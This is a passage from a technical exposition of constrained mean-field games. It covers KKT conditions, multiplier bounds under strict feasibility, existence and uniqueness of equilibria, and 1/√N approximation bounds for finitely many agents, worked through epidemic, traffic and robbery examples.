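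Finding an equilibrium is harder than solving the program because the program's coefficients depend on L, and consistency requires the solution d to equal L. If d = L, the program's second equation becomes the rule by which the population evolves, so any policy recovered from L generates L.

### Optimality conditions

The next step replaces "d is optimal" with a list of equations and inequalities that can be checked. Let λ contain one multiplier for each cost limit, with no negative entries, and let vₜ(s) be a number for each time and state, with vₜ₊₁ taken as zero after the last period. An occupation measure d that satisfies the linear program's requirements is optimal exactly when some λ and v meet these conditions:

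- For every time, state and action, vₜ(s) ≥ rₜ(s, a, Lₜ) − λ·cₜ(s, a, Lₜ) + Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a, Lₜ) vₜ₊₁(s′).
- This holds with equality wherever dₜ(s, a) is above zero.
- The multiplier of any limit that d does not fully use is zero.

Together with the program's requirements, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They describe an agent that is penalized by λ per unit of cost. Here vₜ(s) is at least the best expected total of rewards minus penalties from state s onwards, and the agent uses only actions that achieve vₜ(s). So a Bellman equation applies once λ is known, but λ depends on the agent's costs over the whole run.

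In the two-day epidemic with γ0 = 0.6, the multiplier is 1.357, so being infected on the second day counts as −1 − 1.357 = −2.357, and being healthy counts as zero. On the first day, staying at home is worth −1.5 + 0.5 × (−2.357), or about −2.68. Going out gives a reward half a point higher but raises the risk of infection from 0.5 to 0.712, so it is worth −1 + 0.712 × (−2.357), also about −2.68. The person is indifferent, as the conditions require of anyone who randomises. Adding back the penalty on the permitted risk, 1.357 × 0.6, gives −1.864, the expected reward in the table.

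Guo, Hu and Zhang (2022) used the same approach in *MF-OMO* for mean-field games without cost limits. Hu and Lyu add the limits and their multipliers. A policy π and flow L then form a constrained mean-field equilibrium exactly when π is a policy recovered from L and the KKT conditions for L hold with d = L.

### A bound on the multipliers

The existence proof requires multipliers that stay bounded as the flow varies, which strict feasibility guarantees. Hu and Lyu assume a single δ > 0 such that, for every flow and every cost limit, some policy satisfies all the limits and keeps the corresponding cost at least δ below the chosen one. The policy may depend on the flow and the chosen limit.

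Let rₘₐₓ be the range of rewards, meaning the largest possible reward in any period minus the smallest, over all times, states, actions and population distributions. With T + 1 periods, each multiplier satisfies

λᵢ ≤ (T + 1) rₘₐₓ / δ.

In the simplest case, with one limit, the agent still has a feasible policy if the threshold falls by δ, so it loses at most (T + 1)rₘₐₓ, the largest possible difference in total reward. Each unit of tightening reduces its total reward by at least λ, because the agent gives up its least valuable risks first. The total loss is therefore at least λδ, so λ is at most (T + 1)rₘₐₓ/δ.

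For several limits, let d be an optimal occupation measure and e the occupation measure of the policy that leaves a margin of δ under limit i. Write r·d and c·d for the expected total reward and costs of d. The KKT conditions make d at least as good as e once both pay the penalty:

r·d − λ·(c·d) ≥ r·e − λ·(c·e).

A limit with a positive multiplier is fully used, so λ·(c·d) = λ·γ0. Rearranging gives

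r·d − r·e ≥ λ·(γ0 − c·e) ≥ λᵢδ.

The last step holds because e meets every limit, which makes the dropped terms nonnegative. The left side is at most (T + 1)rₘₐₓ, so dividing by δ gives the bound.

Hu and Lyu's formula looks the same, but they define rₘₐₓ as the maximum reward. That works if no reward is negative. In the epidemic, the highest reward is zero, for a healthy person who goes out, so their formula would make every multiplier zero, but the multiplier at γ0 = 0.6 is 1.36. Guo, Hu and Zhang define rₘₐₓ as the largest absolute value of any reward, which equals the range in the epidemic but can be as little as half of it when some rewards are positive and others negative. The proof requires the range. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy, its multiplier or the range.

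Rewards in the epidemic run from −1.5 to 0, so rₘₐₓ is 1.5. Staying at home keeps the risk at 0.5 for every ℓ, so the margin δ is 0.1 when γ0 = 0.6. The bound is then 2 × 1.5 / 0.1 = 30, about 22 times the equilibrium multiplier. It is loose only because it uses the largest difference in reward that rₘₐₓ allows instead of the actual difference. The equilibrium policy earns 0.1357 more than staying at home, and dividing that by 0.1 gives the multiplier exactly.

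The dependence on δ is harder to improve because the bound must hold for every flow, not only the equilibrium one. When ℓ is just above δ/0.45, the limit barely binds and the multiplier is close to 0.5/δ − 1, which is 4 for a margin of δ = 0.1 and 49 for δ = 0.01.

### From bounded multipliers to an equilibrium

Let Γ(L) be the set of occupation measures that are optimal against L. A flow L is an equilibrium if L ∈ Γ(L). Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists if the following conditions hold.

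1. The flows form a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set. This is immediate, because a flow is a list of probabilities that add up to one at each time.
2. Γ(L) is never empty. Strict feasibility supplies at least one feasible policy, and a linear function always reaches its maximum on a non-empty, closed and bounded set.
3. Γ(L) is convex. The average of two optimal solutions of a linear program is also feasible and earns the same reward.
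4. Γ has a closed graph. That is, if flows L¹, L², … approach L, and best responses d¹, d², … to them approach d, then d is a best response to L.

Proving that the graph is closed takes the most work. Hu and Lyu assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are continuous in the population distribution. Each dⁿ comes with multipliers λⁿ and values vⁿ that satisfy the KKT conditions for Lⁿ. The multipliers are bounded, so a subsequence converges to some λ. The values may not be bounded, because the KKT conditions allow them to be arbitrarily large in states that the agent never reaches. Guo, Hu and Zhang solved the same problem in games without constraints by replacing the values with the true optimal values, which are at most the largest total reward in absolute value. Hu and Lyu do the same, using the optimal values for the reward minus the penalty. The values then have a convergent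 subsequence too, and by continuity the limits d, λ and v satisfy the KKT conditions for L. So d is optimal against L, and Kakutani's theorem applies.

In the usual proof for games without cost limits, which Guo and Laurière give in full, Γ acts on policies instead of flows. Backward induction shows that the value of each action is continuous in the flow, which gives the closed graph without multipliers. This proof assumes only that the rewards and transitions are continuous. With cost limits, the proof also requires strict feasibility.

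Slack can also give the closed graph property without multipliers, much as it keeps feasible sets from changing abruptly in finite games, including those in *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023). If some feasible d′ had a higher reward than d against L, mixing in a little of the strictly feasible policy would give a policy that was feasible and better than dⁿ against every Lⁿ close enough to L, contradicting that dⁿ is a best response. This argument is shorter, but unlike the multiplier argument, it doesn't bound the reward gained by slightly exceeding the constraint limit. An error estimate for finitely many agents needs such a bound.

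### What goes wrong at a limit of 0.5

In the two-day epidemic with γ0 = 0.5, three of Kakutani's four conditions still hold, but the graph of Γ is not closed. The only best response is α = 1 when ℓ = 0 and α = 0 when ℓ > 0, so each Γ(ℓ) is non-empty and convex. As ℓ shrinks towards 0, the best response stays at 0, then jumps to 1 at ℓ = 0.

The same failure appears in the multipliers. When a fraction ℓ of people are out, a person who must stay at home would do so willingly only if the penalty per unit of risk were at least 1.11/ℓ − 1, which is about 10 when ℓ is 0.1 and about 110 when ℓ is 0.01. This penalty grows without bound as ℓ approaches 0, so the sequence of multipliers has no convergent subsequence and the proof fails at this step. Every other assumption holds in this case, so Hu and Lyu use it to show that their theorem would be false without strict feasibility.

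An equilibrium exists whenever γ0 is above 0.5, even slightly. At γ0 = 0.501, people go out with probability 0.047 and the multiplier is about 23. This probability approaches zero as γ0 falls towards 0.5, but "everyone stays at home" is not an equilibrium at 0.5, for the same reason that Ann and Bob's game had no equilibrium when Ann could accept no risk. This does not settle whether finite versions of the epidemic also lack an equilibrium at 0.5.

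### Checking strict feasibility

The simplest way to check strict feasibility is to look for one policy whose cost does not depend on the population. In the epidemic, if a person stays at home every day, their probability of being infected halves each day, whatever anyone else does. If half the population is infected on the first of eleven days, such a person is infected for about 9% of those days in expectation, so strict feasibility holds for any limit above that. Hu and Lyu use a limit of 25% in one experiment with this version of the epidemic, which leaves a margin of about 16 percentage points.

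If no such policy is available, one has to find the lowest cost an agent can achieve against each flow, and then the flow that maximizes it. A linear program gives the lowest cost against a given flow, but the search over flows is generally not convex. The search also has to include flows that no policy could generate, because the assumption covers them too.

*Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021), which studies two-player games, distinguishes the usual Slater condition from a stronger uniform version. In a mean-field game with finitely many states and actions, requiring the same δ against every flow does not strengthen the usual condition. The largest margin an agent can achieve varies continuously with the flow, and the set of flows is closed and bounded, so if the margin is positive for every flow, it has a positive minimum.

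It also matters little whether one policy leaves a margin under all the limits or each limit has its own policy. With k limits, averaging the occupation measures of the k policies gives a single policy with a margin of at least δ/k under every limit. Requiring a single policy, as Hu and Lyu do for finite games, therefore only makes δ smaller.

A game can also have an equilibrium without strict feasibility. Hu and Lyu consider a rule that people must go out on at least a given fraction of days, and conclude from their theorem that an equilibrium exists for any fraction below 1. At a fraction of 1 there is no slack, but the only feasible policy is to go out every day, so that policy is an equilibrium. The failure at γ0 = 0.5 requires a feasible set that jumps as the population changes. If neither the costs nor the transition probabilities depend on the population, the feasible occupation measures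 are the same for every flow, and an equilibrium exists as long as there is at least one feasible policy.

### When the equilibrium is unique

The existence theorem allows many equilibria. Hu and Lyu prove that there is only one equilibrium flow if, in addition, the transition probabilities and the constraints do not depend on the population, and the rewards are monotone in the sense of Lasry and Lions. Monotone means that for any two different flows L¹ and L²,

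Σ [rₜ(s, a, L¹ₜ) − rₜ(s, a, L²ₜ)] [L¹ₜ(s, a) − L²ₜ(s, a)] < 0,

summed over times, states and actions. Roughly, an action becomes less rewarding as more agents take it. Guo and Laurière give the example of a reward that falls in proportion to the fraction of agents in the same state taking the same action. The sum is then a negative multiple of the squared distance between the two distributions at each time.

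The proof takes a few lines. Suppose L¹ and L² are two different equilibrium flows, and write r(L)·d for the expected total reward of occupation measure d against flow L. Since transitions and constraints do not depend on the population, an agent facing L¹ could choose L² as its occupation measure, and the other way round. Each flow is a best response to itself, so

r(L¹)·L¹ ≥ r(L¹)·L² and r(L²)·L² ≥ r(L²)·L¹.

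Adding these inequalities and collecting terms gives

[r(L¹) − r(L²)]·(L¹ − L²) ≥ 0,

which contradicts monotonicity. The policy is then unique as well, except in states that agents never reach, because the flow records how often agents take each action in each state.

These assumptions suit a congestion game in which drivers choose roads each day, dislike traffic, and must keep their expected spending on fixed tolls within a budget. They exclude the epidemic because other people's outings change the chance of infection. The epidemic's rewards also violate the assumptions, since they depend only on a person's own state and action, which makes the sum above always zero instead of negative. Yet the two-day version has exactly one equilibrium for every γ0 above 0.5, because people never go out more as ℓ rises. The theorem's conditions are therefore not necessary for uniqueness.

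Guo, Hu and Zhang, however, regard uniqueness and monotonicity as the exception in mean-field games. In their counterexample, which Guo and Laurière present as a model of animals avoiding predators, a herd can gather in any of several places. An animal is safest where the rest of the herd is, so if two places are equally good and better than the others, gathering at either is an equilibrium.

A constraint can also create several equilibria in a game that would otherwise have one. Suppose people prefer to go out at night however many others are out, and a person who goes out is robbed with probability 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is the fraction of people who are out. Without a constraint, everyone goes out. Now suppose each person goes out with probability α and must keep their chance of being robbed at or below 0.1, so that α(1 − ℓ) ≤ 0.1. Everyone going out is still an equilibrium, because no one is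 then robbed. But there are two more, in which people go out with probability of about 0.113 or 0.887 and their chance of being robbed is exactly 0.1.

Strict feasibility holds in this example because anyone can avoid all risk by staying at home. Adding a slight dislike of crowds to the rewards for both staying in and going out would make them monotone without changing any of the three equilibria. The only uniqueness condition that fails is the one on the constraints, since the risk of going out depends on how many others do. Someone facing nearly empty streets cannot go out as often as people do in the busier equilibria, so the comparison that the uniqueness proof relies on cannot be made.

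## Why a mean-field equilibrium is nearly an equilibrium for finitely many agents

Without cost limits, if all N agents use the policy π from a mean-field equilibrium with flow L, no agent can gain more than 2e_N by switching, where the error e_N shrinks roughly as 1/√N. Cost limits complicate the proof, partly because they change which deviations an agent may make.

Suppose agent 1 switches to a policy π′ while the other N − 1 agents keep π. The proof is a chain of inequalities:

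V⁽¹⁾(π′, π, …, π) ≤ V(π′, L) + e_N

≤ V(π, L) + e_N

≤ V⁽¹⁾(π, π, …, π) + 2e_N.

The middle line holds because π is a best response to L. The other two hold if an agent's payoff in the finite game is always within e_N of its payoff from the same policy against L. Guo and Laurière use this chain too. Most of the proof consists of showing that the empirical distribution stays near L even though agent 1 has deviated.

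### How far the population can stray from the flow

We measure the distance between two distributions by the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, which is at most 2. Let Dₜ be the expected distance between L⁽ᴺ⁾ₜ and Lₜ when agent 1 plays π′.

Assume that rewards and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the population distribution. This means that if the population distribution moves by a distance x, each reward changes by at most Kᵣx, and the distribution of an agent's next state moves by at most Kₚx.

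Given everything that has happened up to time t, each agent's next state is drawn independently, and each agent other than agent 1 then picks an action from π. Agent 1 picks from π′. If it used π in this one period instead, only agent 1 could move from one entry of the empirical distribution to another. Each agent has a weight of 1/N, so the distribution would move by at most 2/N.

With agent 1's action replaced in this way, the N pairs of state and action are independent draws, given the past. Their empirical distribution differs from its mean only through sampling noise. If a pair has average probability q, the fraction of agents with that pair has a standard deviation of at most √(q/N). Let m be the number of possible pairs. The sum of √q over all pairs is largest when they are equally likely, so the empirical distribution differs from its mean by at most √(m/N) on average.

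The mean is what the flow's updating rule produces when it starts from L⁽ᴺ⁾ₜ instead of Lₜ. By symmetry, it depends only on how many agents are in each state taking each action, because all agents have the same transition probabilities and, after the replacement, the same policy. Starting from L⁽ᴺ⁾ₜ distributes the agents differently, which moves the result by at most Dₜ on average. It also changes the transition probabilities they face, which adds at most KₚDₜ. The total is at most κDₜ, where κ = 1 + Kₚ.

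Together these bounds give

Dₜ₊₁ ≤ κDₜ + √(m/N) + 2/N.

At time 0 there is no earlier error to pass on, so D₀ ≤ √(m/N) + 2/N. Applying the inequality repeatedly gives

Dₜ ≤ (1 + κ + … + κᵗ)(√(m/N) + 2/N).

In a game with four state-action pairs and 10,000 agents, sampling noise adds at most 0.02 each period, while the choice of action by the deviator, agent 1, adds only 0.0002. Dₜ already includes the effects of anything agent 1 did earlier, such as infecting other people.

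The proof relies on the bound being the same for every π′. The most profitable deviation may change as N grows, so showing that the error vanishes for each fixed deviation would not be enough.

The factor κ is a worst case. In *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) use a finer factor that also measures how much an agent's next state depends on its current state and action. If this dependence is weak enough, the factor can be less than 1, so old errors shrink instead of growing.

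### From the population to one agent's payoff

Agent 1's payoff in the finite game can differ from V(π′, L) because its rewards depend on L⁽ᴺ⁾ₜ instead of Lₜ. This changes its expected reward at time t by at most KᵣDₜ.

The transition probabilities at time t also differ, which moves the distribution of agent 1's next state by at most KₚDₜ on average. The next state affects the agent's total reward over the remaining T − t periods. That total can vary by at most (T − t)rₘₐₓ, where rₘₐₓ is again the range of rewards in one period. Moving a probability distribution by a distance x changes an expected value by at most x/2 times the range of possible values, so the different transitions at time t change the payoff by at most ½(T − t)rₘₐₓKₚDₜ.

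Adding both effects over all periods and inserting the bound on Dₜ gives

e_N = (√(m/N) + 2/N) × Σ (1 + κ + … + κᵗ) [Kᵣ + ½(T − t) rₘₐₓ Kₚ],

with the sum running from t = 0 to T. The sum does not depend on N, so e_N falls in proportion to 1/√N when N is large, though the powers of κ can make it very large in a long game.

This proves the first inequality in the chain. The second compares two policies against the same fixed flow, so it adds no error. If the mean-field game has been solved only approximately, so that π is within η of the best response to L, this step adds η to the total error. The third inequality is the same payoff estimate with π in place of π′. The term 2/N disappears here because nobody deviates, but keeping it makes the formula simpler.

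In the two-day epidemic, rewards do not depend directly on the population, so Kᵣ = 0. The probability of remaining infected after going out rises by 0.45 times the fraction of people who are out, which makes Kₚ = 0.45. Only two pairs are possible on the first day, since everyone starts infected, and being infected on the second costs one point. The formula then gives

2e_N = 0.45 (√(2/N) + 2/N),

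or about 0.073 for 100 people and 0.0065 for 10,000. Here the bound is pessimistic. In the equilibrium without a limit everyone goes out for certain, and no one can gain anything by staying at home, whatever N is.

Yardim and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for finite-horizon games, of order H²(1 + κ + … + κᴴ⁻¹)/√N, where H is the number of periods and κ now stands for their finer factor. They wanted an explicit bound because a proof of convergence alone leaves open the possibility that N must be astronomically large. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) also gives an error of order 1/√N for Nash equilibria when states, actions and time are all discrete. For correlated equilibria, in which agents receive randomly chosen recommendations, its error bound shrinks more slowly, as N^(−1/4). The proof is harder in this case because the number of agents following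 each policy is also random.

### Propagation of chaos

The proof never assumes that agents are independent over the whole game. It uses only the fact that each period brings fresh, independent randomness.

Propagation of chaos is the property that agents who start out independent stay nearly independent over time ("chaos" here means statistical independence). Two agents who faced exactly the flow L, each with their own random draws, would be completely independent. In a large population, they face the empirical distribution instead, which is close to L.

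Suppose that in the two-day epidemic everyone goes out with probability 1/2. If there are two people, their infections on the second day have a correlation of about 0.10. With 100 people, the correlation between any two is about 0.0016, and it continues to fall in proportion to 1/N as the number of people N grows.

These correlations still matter for the population as a whole because the number of pairs grows so quickly. In this example, they make the variance of the fraction infected about 16% higher than if people had the same risk but were independent. That percentage stays about the same as N grows, even though the variance shrinks to zero. Treating people as independent would understate this variance, so the proof has to follow errors from one period to the next.

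Carmona and Wang (2018), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Extended Finite State Mean Field Games*, handle the deviator differently. They work in continuous time and assume that an agent's transitions do not depend on the population. They first calculate how far the empirical distribution strays from its mean when nobody deviates. The agents are then independent, so the fraction in any one state has a variance of at most 1/(4N). Next, they reweight each possible history by how much more or less likely the deviation makes it. Only one agent's behaviour changes, so the average squared weight stays below a constant that does not depend on N.

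Their model also lets payoffs depend on the distribution of actions, and actions can vary continuously. As the number of agents grows, an empirical distribution approaches a continuous one more slowly in higher dimensions, so their error bound falls more slowly when an action consists of many numbers. This slowdown does not occur when the number of actions is finite.

### Which deviations the result covers

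A comparison of these results should account for what a deviator is allowed to know. It might see only its own current state, or it might also remember its past, observe the empirical distribution, or see every other agent's full history. More information allows more deviations, so a result that covers better-informed deviators is stronger.

Saldi and colleagues use the narrowest of these classes. Agents in their finite game can observe the empirical distribution and remember the past, but a deviation may depend only on the time and the agent's current state. They call a set of policies a Markov–Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain by such a deviation. They chose this definition because they wanted an approximate equilibrium that was simpler to compute and that agents could follow without information about others.

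Saldi and colleagues prove that an agent facing a fixed flow cannot do better by remembering its past states and actions. A mean-field equilibrium is therefore a full Nash equilibrium of the mean-field game, not just a Markov–Nash equilibrium.

In the finite game, a player could gain a little from information about others. For example, a person who sees that unusually few infected people are out today could decide to go out. The gain is small because the empirical distribution is rarely far from L. With finitely many states and actions and Lipschitz rewards and transitions, the bound of 2e_N holds even for deviators who see everything.

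To see why, suppose agent 1 knows the present and past states and actions of all agents when it chooses. The other agents' draws are still independent given the past, and agent 1's action still moves the empirical distribution by at most 2/N, so the bound on Dₜ does not change. Now let vₜ(s) be the most that an agent in state s can earn from time t onwards against L. By the Bellman equation,

rₜ(s, a, Lₜ) + Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a, Lₜ) vₜ₊₁(s′) ≤ vₜ(s)

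for every action a, whatever information led the agent to choose it. If rewards and transitions followed L exactly, adding these inequalities over time would show that agent 1 earns at most V(π, L). They actually follow L⁽ᴺ⁾, and the same calculation as before shows that this difference is worth at most e_N. So agent 1 earns at most V(π, L) + e_N even with full information.

The other agents, however, must keep using policies that depend only on their own states. If they reacted to what agent 1 did, one deviation could change everyone's behaviour at once, and its effect would no longer be of order 1/N. Carmona and Wang let players observe the entire past of every player's state, but the policy they take from the mean-field game uses only a player's own past.

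The theorem of Saldi and colleagues is more general in other ways. It allows a continuum of states, unbounded costs, and an infinite horizon with discounted costs. They also prove it for a finite horizon. Like the argument above, their induction removes the deviator from the population, bounds the sampling noise of the other N − 1 agents, and then uses continuity to carry the result forward one period.

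Their theorem assumes only a form of continuity, not a Lipschitz bound, so it gives no rate. It guarantees that for every ε > 0 the policy is an ε-Markov–Nash equilibrium once there are enough agents, but it doesn't specify how many are enough.

Saldi and colleagues also assume that the equilibrium policy varies continuously with the agent's state. Otherwise, a tiny change in agents' states could cause a large change in their actions. They concede that continuity is hard to guarantee in general, though it holds in their main example if there is always a single best action. The problem doesn't arise with finitely many states, because a state can't change by an arbitrarily small amount.

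### When transitions ignore the population

The proof becomes much shorter if the population affects only rewards. Guo and Laurière prove this case in about a page. Their result covers deviations that depend on time and the agent's own state.

If transitions do not depend on the population, agents cannot affect one another's states. The other N − 1 agents are then independent, and at each time t each agent's state-action pair has exactly the distribution Lₜ. The law of large numbers therefore applies at every time without induction. Agent 1's path is also the same as it would be against the flow, so only the rewards can differ.

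Guo and Laurière bound the distance between the empirical distribution and the flow by 1/N for the deviator plus the sampling error of the others. (They measure distance by the largest difference in any one entry, which is why they have 1/N instead of 2/N.) They assume only that rewards are continuous, so they too obtain convergence without a rate. If rewards are Lipschitz, the same argument gives

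e_N = (T + 1) Kᵣ (√(m/N) + 2/N).

Errors no longer build up through κ, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of periods.

Their example of a congestion reward shows what the error consists of. Suppose each of N drivers chooses once between two roads and loses points equal to the fraction of drivers on the same road. The first road is worth 0.4 points more than the second when both are empty. In the mean-field equilibrium, each driver takes the first road with probability 0.7, because the extra crowding there then cancels its advantage.

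In a game with 100 drivers, the first road is slightly better. A driver adds the same 1/100 to the crowding on whichever road they choose, and the other 99 drivers make up only 99% of the traffic, so the expected difference in crowding caused by those 99 is 0.396 instead of 0.4. A driver who switches to the first road for certain gains 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012 points.

The bound 2e_N is 0.161, more than a hundred times as large. The two differ so much because this reward is linear in the fraction of drivers on each road, so random fluctuations in traffic cancel out on average. Only the driver's own weight remains, which is of order 1/N.

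The simpler theorem covers many models of crowds and markets in which agents control their own movements but dislike crowding or compete on price. It does not cover the epidemic, where going out changes other people's chances of infection.

### Shocks that hit everyone and agents that stay large

Sampling noise averages out because the agents' random shocks are independent. Common noise, such as bad weather or a change in interest rates, does not average out because it affects all agents at once.

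Suppose a new variant of a disease is equally likely to be mild or severe. Each person catches it independently, with probability 0.2 if it is mild and 0.6 if it is severe. As N grows, the fraction of people infected approaches either 0.2 or 0.6, not the average of 0.4, and its standard deviation never falls below 0.2. A model with one deterministic flow would therefore be wrong even for an infinite population.

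The limit model instead needs a random flow, with a different path for each possible sequence of shocks. Consistency requires the flow to match the distribution of an agent's state and action given the shocks so far. If everyone observes the shocks, policies can depend on them, and the proof still works because the agents' remaining randomness is independent once the shocks are known.

If people cannot observe the shocks, their own history becomes useful. Someone who catches the new variant should raise their estimate of the chance that it is severe from 50% to 75%, and should remember this after recovering. Policies that depend only on the current state may then not be good enough. Seeing the population would also help. Guo and Laurière note that researchers have developed policies that take the population distribution as an input, partly to deal with common noise.

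A large agent causes a different problem. If one agent always makes up a share w of the population, its choices can move the population distribution by up to 2w, however many small agents there are, so the term 2/N in the proof becomes 2w and does not vanish. An agent may also be large because of its role, such as a government that sets the rules in an epidemic. Carmona and Wang mention a cybersecurity model in which a single hacker affects the risks and payoffs of all computer users.

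Models of this kind, called major–minor mean-field games, keep the large agent as a separate player. The small agents respond to both the flow and the large agent, but no single small agent can affect either. The large agent cannot take the flow as given when it considers a deviation, because changing its policy alters how the small agents' states evolve. If the large agent's state is random, the flow is random too, and the large agent acts as a source of common noise for the small agents.

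## What constraints change in the argument

For games without cost limits, the proof used the inequality V(π′, L) ≤ V(π, L), where π is the equilibrium policy, π′ is a deviation and L is the flow. With cost limits, this inequality may not hold. The policy π is the best of those that meet the thresholds against L, but a deviation has to meet them among N agents, where the empirical distribution replaces L. A policy that meets the thresholds among N agents but slightly exceeds them against L might earn more than π.

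### Limits that other agents cannot affect

The problem does not arise if an agent's feasible set is the same whatever the others do. Any deviation open to agent 1 in the finite game is then also open to it against L, so agent 1 can gain at most 2e_N, the same bound as without constraints. The policy π also satisfies its constraints exactly in the finite game, so ε2 is zero. The argument needs no slack and holds even if π is the only feasible policy.

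Subscription constraints and fixed action sets are of this kind, and so is a limit on expected cost if neither the costs nor the transition probabilities depend on the population.

In the example of drivers choosing between two roads, the first road is worth 0.4 points more when both are empty. Suppose it now charges a toll of 1 and each driver may spend at most 0.6 on average. In the mean-field equilibrium, drivers then take the first road with probability 0.6, down from 0.7 without the budget. At that level of traffic the first road is still 0.2 points better, so everyone spends the full allowance. With 100 drivers its advantage is 0.202 points, so each driver still does best by using it as often as the budget permits. The mean-field policy is therefore an exact equilibrium of the finite game, whereas without the budget a driver could gain 0.0012 points by switching away from the mean-field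 policy.

*Linear Quadratic Mean Field Game with Control Input Constraint* (Hu, Huang and Li, 2016) treats a case of this kind in continuous time. Each agent controls its own state, which also depends on the population's average state, and is penalized for its effort and its distance from that average. Its control must stay in a fixed convex set that does not depend on the average state, as when an investor may not sell short. At each moment, the best control is the point of the set nearest to the one the agent would otherwise choose, in a distance weighted by the penalty on effort. The mean-field policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, even against deviations that use the random shocks of all agents.

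### Policies that are feasible in only one of the games

When costs depend on the population, the feasible sets of the mean-field game and the finite-agent game differ slightly. In the robbery example, a person who goes out is robbed with probability 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is the fraction of people who are out. Each person must keep their overall probability of being robbed at or below 0.1, and an evening out is worth one point. In one of the mean-field equilibria, everyone goes out with probability 0.1127.

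Among 100 people, someone who goes out adds 1/100 to the crowd, which makes the streets slightly safer. A deviator can therefore go out with probability 0.1138 and stay within the limit, gaining 0.0011 points. Against L, the same policy has a risk of 0.1010. The mean-field equilibrium condition compares π only with policies whose risk against L is at most 0.1, so it does not rule out this deviation.

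In the epidemic example, going out makes the crowd more dangerous. When each person's risk is limited to 0.6 in the two-day version, the mean-field policy is to go out with probability 0.4714. If 100 people follow it, each has a risk of 0.6011, which exceeds the limit, even though no one can gain by switching to a policy that meets it.

Both discrepancies shrink as N grows. The proof that an agent's expected reward among N agents is close to its reward against L also applies to its costs, because costs, like rewards, accumulate over time. Let e bound the difference between the two games in the expected total reward and in every expected total cost, for every policy agent 1 might use. If a deviation π′ meets the thresholds among N agents, then each of its costs against L exceeds its threshold by at most e, so agent 1 could use π′ against L if every threshold were looser by e. It remains to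 determine how much reward agent 1 could gain from the looser thresholds.

### What a looser threshold is worth

Let V*(γ) be the highest reward an agent can earn against L when its thresholds are γ. Since π is an equilibrium policy, the flow L satisfies the KKT conditions with some multipliers λ and values v. For each time, state and action, define

zₜ(s, a) = vₜ(s) − rₜ(s, a, Lₜ) + λ·cₜ(s, a, Lₜ) − Σ pₜ(s′ | s, a, Lₜ) vₜ₊₁(s′).

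This is the loss, including penalties, from taking action a in state s instead of a best action. The KKT conditions ensure it is never negative.

Now take any occupation measure d that some policy produces against L. Multiply each zₜ(s, a) by dₜ(s, a) and add up the results. Nearly all the values v cancel, because the probability of arriving in a state equals the probability of being there. Guo and Laurière do this calculation for an MDP without cost limits. With penalties included, it gives

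[Σ μ0(s) v₀(s) + λ·γ] − r·d = Σ dₜ(s, a) zₜ(s, a) + λ·(γ − c·d),

where r·d and c·d are the expected total reward and costs of d. The expression in square brackets is the objective of the dual linear program, in which v and λ are the variables.

If d meets the thresholds γ, neither term on the right can be negative, so the bracket is an upper bound on the reward of d. For d = L and γ = γ0, both terms are zero by the KKT conditions, so the bracket equals V*(γ0). Next, raise every threshold by e and keep the same v and λ. The losses zₜ do not involve the thresholds, so the bracket is still an upper bound on what an agent can earn. It has grown by e times the sum of the multipliers, which proves that

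V*(γ0 + e) ≤ V*(γ0) + e(λ₁ + … + λₖ).

This holds for large increases as well as small ones. In convex optimisation terms, the multipliers are subgradients of the optimal value, a general fact that *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) uses to analyse learning algorithms. With one limit, a straight line of slope λ touches the graph of V* at γ0 and lies on or above the graph everywhere.

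Under strict feasibility, each multiplier is at most (T + 1)rₘₐₓ/δ, so loosening k thresholds by e each raises the best reward by at most k(T + 1)rₘₐₓe/δ.

In the robbery example, an agent earns one point per outing and runs a risk of 0.8873 each time, so the multiplier is 1/0.8873, or about 1.127. Against L, the deviator exceeds the limit by 0.00101. Multiplying this excess by the multiplier gives 0.0011, exactly the deviator's gain.

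### The approximation theorem

For any deviation π′ that meets agent 1's thresholds in the finite game, the chain of inequalities is now

V⁽¹⁾(π′, π, …, π) ≤ V(π′, L) + e

≤ V*(γ0 + e) + e

≤ V(π, L) + e + k(T + 1)rₘₐₓe/δ

≤ V⁽¹⁾(π, π, …, π) + 2e + k(T + 1)rₘₐₓe/δ.

If nobody deviates, each of an agent's k costs exceeds its threshold by at most e, so the feasibility gap is at most e√k.

This is how Hu and Lyu prove their approximation theorem. They assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are Lipschitz in the population distribution. They also assume that there is a δ > 0 such that, against every flow, a single policy keeps all the costs at or below γ0 − δ. Let π be a constrained mean-field equilibrium policy, and let N be large enough that e ≤ δ. If all N agents follow π, their policies form an (ε1, ε2)-Nash equilibrium with

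ε1 = e(2 + k(T + 1)rₘₐₓ/δ) and ε2 = e√k.

A small margin δ weakens the guarantee on deviations, because agents may then be willing to give up a lot of reward to raise their limits slightly. The margin affects ε2 only through the requirement that e ≤ δ.

Once the mean-field game has been solved, the formula for ε1 can be tightened. The proof uses the multipliers only at the equilibrium flow, so their actual sum can replace k(T + 1)rₘₐₓ/δ. In the two-day epidemic with a limit of 0.6, the multiplier is 1.36 and the general bound on it is 30, so ε1 falls from 32e to 3.36e. If the multipliers are unknown, they can be bounded using the rewards of two policies. For a single limit, *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) bounds the multiplier by the difference in reward between the optimal policy and a strictly feasible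 one, divided by the margin by which the strictly feasible policy satisfies the limit.

Using one e for everything also hides the units, since rewards may be in points and costs in probabilities of infection. If eᵣ bounds the error in the reward and eᵢ the error in cost i, the same proof gives

ε1 = 2eᵣ + λ₁e₁ + … + λₖeₖ.

Each multiplier converts an error in a cost into an amount of reward.

### One policy with room under every limit

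Hu and Lyu needed less slack to prove that a mean-field equilibrium exists. A different policy could serve for each limit, as long as it left a margin of δ under that limit and met the others.

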